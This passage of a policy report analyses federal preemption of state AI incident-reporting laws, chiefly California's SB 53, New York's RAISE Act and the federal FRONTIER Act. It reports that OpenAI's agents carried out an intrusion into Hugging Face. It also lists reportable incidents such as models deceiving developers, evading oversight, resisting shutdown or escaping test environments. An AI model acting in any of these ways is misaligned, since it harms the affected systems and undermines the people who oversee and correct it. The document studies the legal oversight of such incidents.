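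The broadband condition applies to a state's "non-deployment" money from a $42.5 billion program, roughly what is left after the state pays to build networks. A state that lost the money would keep its AI law. It would also have a good argument in court, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to make conditions on federal grants clear, and Congress created the program in 2021 without any condition about AI. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

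The White House had more success with a letter opposing Utah's HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill would have used the same thresholds as SB 53 and required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Such pressure can work on a Republican legislature that hasn't yet voted, but it is much less likely to make California or New York repeal a law.

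### The bills that would preempt

In March 2026 the White House published a plan asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reported that states would keep powers such as protecting children, preventing fraud, zoning, and deciding how their own agencies use AI. None of these powers clearly covers a duty to report catastrophic incidents.

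Biometric Update also described Senate talks on combining preemption with bills on children's online safety and deepfakes. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said the package would preempt only state laws on the subjects it covered. If so, SB 53 would remain in force, because none of the named bills concerns frontier AI incidents.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more relevant proposal on 4 June 2026, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they then split it into 11 bills. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since been rewriting. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June.

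| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Trahan's rewrite, November | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Incidents such as loss of control, with no harm needed, but not deception of the developer | Unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, deception of the developer, or harm from a catastrophic risk | More than in July | Evading oversight, resisting shutdown, access to or theft of weights, and some dangerous capabilities |
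| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Not yet public | 7 days |
| Recipient | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Not yet public | Secretary of Commerce |
| Effect on state laws | Bars laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Displaces only weaker laws | The sponsor's announcement mentions none |
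| Status | Split into separate bills | Sent to two House committees in July | Summary published on 19 November, full text not released | Sent to a House committee in June |

The FRONTIER Act's duty to report is broader than either state's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill covers the same four kinds of incident as SB 53 but does not require death or injury for loss of control or unauthorized access to weights to be reportable. A developer would have to report that hackers had copied a model's complete weights even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would very probably have counted as a loss of control. In the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), the Canary Institute interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment and asks the sponsors to define "loss of control" to make this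 explicit.

The bill benefited from being introduced two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible for the intrusion. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of the sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin, as saying this was exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

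The penalties are also heavier. The maximum is $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to

30 × $1 million = $30 million,

against $1 million for the same delay in California. The summary doesn't limit this penalty to large developers, as both states do.

According to the Canary commentary, the bill requires a report to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and it gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents. It also provides no money for the office. Unless later regulations required more, a federal official would learn about as little from a developer's report as an official at Cal OES does now.

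### What the states would keep

The July version would forbid states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on the three subjects it covers. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but the word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, which would include SB 53's, or only duties that a state creates after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in force. A court would probably choose the first meaning, because the second would preserve the laws that the sponsors wanted to replace. The sponsors could remove the doubt by naming the three laws in the bill.

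The word "substantive" leaves states a smaller opening. California could drop its own definition and deadline, require only that developers send Cal OES a copy of each federal report, and argue that this duty is merely procedural. The act would partly meet the need for such copies by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and help enforce it. In California, the reports would then go to the attorney general, who can sue the developer. Legislators abandoned that arrangement in 2025, when they moved reports to Cal OES.

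Other parts of the state laws would probably survive:

- Cal OES could still accept reports from the public, because this imposes no duty on developers.
- SB 53's whistleblower chapter isn't about transparency, audits or incident reporting. Employees would lose the protection for disclosing breaches of the state duties that no longer applied, but they could still disclose a catastrophic danger. The state's general whistleblower law also protects disclosures of federal violations.
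- General laws would remain, so California could continue its lawsuit against OpenAI over unfair competition and public nuisance.

The second item matters because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, an omission that ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* and the Canary commentary both criticize. An employee in a state with weaker laws could lose her job for telling the Under Secretary about an unreported incident.

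The June draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model, but preserved state rules on activities after deployment. It defined development as what a developer does before deployment. A state might therefore have lost reports about an agent that a company was using internally but kept reports about a model already on sale. Trahan's office nevertheless said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of all three states. Bullock (2026) noted in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how courts would read it.

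### Conflict with federal policy

Until Congress acts, opponents of the state laws have to rely on existing federal law and the Constitution. Their weakest argument is that SB 53 conflicts with the administration's policy of light regulation. It is weak because a policy isn't a law, and states are free to disagree with it.

The argument for federal override is stronger when a federal law requires secrecy. If an incident happened during classified work, federal rules on classified information would override the duty to report it to Cal OES. SB 53 already gives way to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it. But such conflicts would excuse only particular reports and leave the duty in place for everyone else.

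The administration could cite one Supreme Court case for a broader claim. In American Insurance Association v. Garamendi (2003), the court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose their Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. That was also a disclosure law, but the ruling depended on the president's power over foreign affairs. Trump's September 2026 accord is with six private technology companies, not a foreign government. An agreement with another country that limited who could receive reports of AI incidents would be a closer match.

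### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not burden that commerce too much, even where Congress has passed no law. The executive order lists this limit among the grounds for the task force's suits. California won the leading recent case over this limit.

In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Californians import nearly all their pork, so the law mostly affected farms elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled that large effects in other states do not by themselves make a state law invalid. The farmers also argued, under a test from an older case, that the law's burdens clearly exceeded its local benefits. They lost that argument by five votes to four.

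SB 53's reporting duty is easier to defend than the pork law. It doesn't favor local companies, since several of the developers it covers are based in California. It requires a short form after a rare event, while farmers had to rebuild barns to comply with the pork law. It also plausibly benefits California, because an AI agent can attack a Los Angeles hospital's network from anywhere.

The patchwork argument is that burdens add up when every state has its own rule. Courts have accepted a version of this where companies couldn't practically obey several states at once. In Southern Pacific v. Arizona (1945), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on the length of trains, which railways could satisfy only by breaking up trains near the border or running shorter ones across several states. A developer doesn't have to change its model to file a second report. If all 50 states required reports,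 it would have to file at least 50, which would be irritating during an emergency but wouldn't stop it from doing business.

SB 53 is most vulnerable to legal challenge when it covers incidents that have no connection with California. Suppose a Texas company trains a frontier model in Texas, has never released it, and has no staff or customers in California. If an agent using the model breaks a technician's wrist in Houston, SB 53 on its face requires the company to report the injury to California. The pork law, by contrast, applied to meat sold in California. A court could refuse to apply SB 53 to the Houston incident without striking down the law. The RAISE Act largely avoids this problem because it has a territorial limit.

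### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts have usually been more tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain facts about its products than of rules that make it state opinions on contested subjects.

Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, give the industry arguments against the state laws. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the court sided with X against a law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, in reports that the state would publish. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), it upheld a block on a rule that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to give those assessments to the Attorney General on request. The law kept the assessments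 confidential, so confidentiality alone doesn't protect a reporting requirement from being blocked.

Incident reporting requirements still look legally safe. Both of those laws required companies to give their views on other people's speech. SB 53 requires them to report when an agent got out of control and what happened next, which is closer to a drug maker's report of a side effect or a factory's report of an injury. Regulators have collected such reports for decades.

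Only one item on the form resembles an opinion, the explanation of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A company that believes its model never escaped control might object to writing that it did. It could write that the event "may" qualify, and if a court found even that too much, the court could strike the item and leave the other three. The duty to publish a framework is more vulnerable, because the developer must publicly state, under its own name, how it assesses a danger whose size experts dispute. A ruling against that duty wouldn't necessarily affect the reports.

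Federal transparency rules, like state ones, are subject to the First Amendment. The Canary commentary points out that nothing in the FRONTIER Act makes its ban on state laws depend on its own duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban could remain and leave no transparency rules. The same could happen with incident reports, though it is less likely because the reports are easier to defend. The commentary says adding one sentence would fix this. The June draft limited how long such a gap could last by making both the ban and the federal duties expire after three years.

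### One national rule or several

Companies and their allies argue for preemption mainly on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, including those on hiring software and chatbots, and incident reports by a handful of companies would account for almost none of it.

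The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for incident reporting than for most other areas of AI regulation. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which is hostile to the state laws, says there are several patchworks, each on a different topic. For incident reporting, California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident and differ mainly on deadlines and who receives the reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state proposals that became law were modest and resembled existing industry practice, and suggested that Congress could use them as a blueprint.

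The laboratories have partly adopted that idea. When New York's law passed, Anthropic said the two state laws should inspire Congress. OpenAI has used "reverse federalism" to describe an approach in which states pass matching laws first and a national standard follows. This suits large developers, which get a single set of rules that they can help write, but it depends on states being free to legislate first.

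State legislators have objected most strongly to losing that freedom. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, which they expected the industry to "weaponize" in court. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, listed two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, among the groups scrutinizing its preemption clause.

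Bullock, who works at LawAI, makes the best case for trading state duties on reporting, transparency and audits for strong federal ones. He thinks that only the federal government has the staff and expertise for difficult AI regulation, and that such a trade would be "a very reasonable compromise". He opposed the June draft because its ban went further than its federal duties. The July bill came much closer to an even trade. It might improve incident reporting, since the federal government would learn of thefts and escapes that no state now requires anyone to report. But Cal OES and the DFS office could no longer count on hearing about an incident that endangered their own residents.

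### A federal floor

Trahan's November summary instead proposes what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes.

Her version has the political advantage because Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends in early January, the bill lapses and someone has to reintroduce it. President Trump could veto a bill that leaves the stricter state laws in place.

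A federal floor would need a rule for deciding which law is more protective. If the final bill keeps the July version's 72-hour deadline and broad definition of an incident, SB 53's reporting duty would be weaker on both counts, and the federal law would probably override it. New York's law is harder to compare because its definition is narrower than the federal one, but it has the reasonable-belief trigger and the 24-hour rule for emergencies. The federal law would probably override New York's if judges compared the laws as a whole, but the 24-hour rule might survive if they compared individual provisions.

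If California legislators adopt the 48-hour deadline and wider loss-of-control category that the governor's advisers recommended, the state would have a strong claim to keep at least the deadline. Developers would then have to report the same incident to both the federal government and California.
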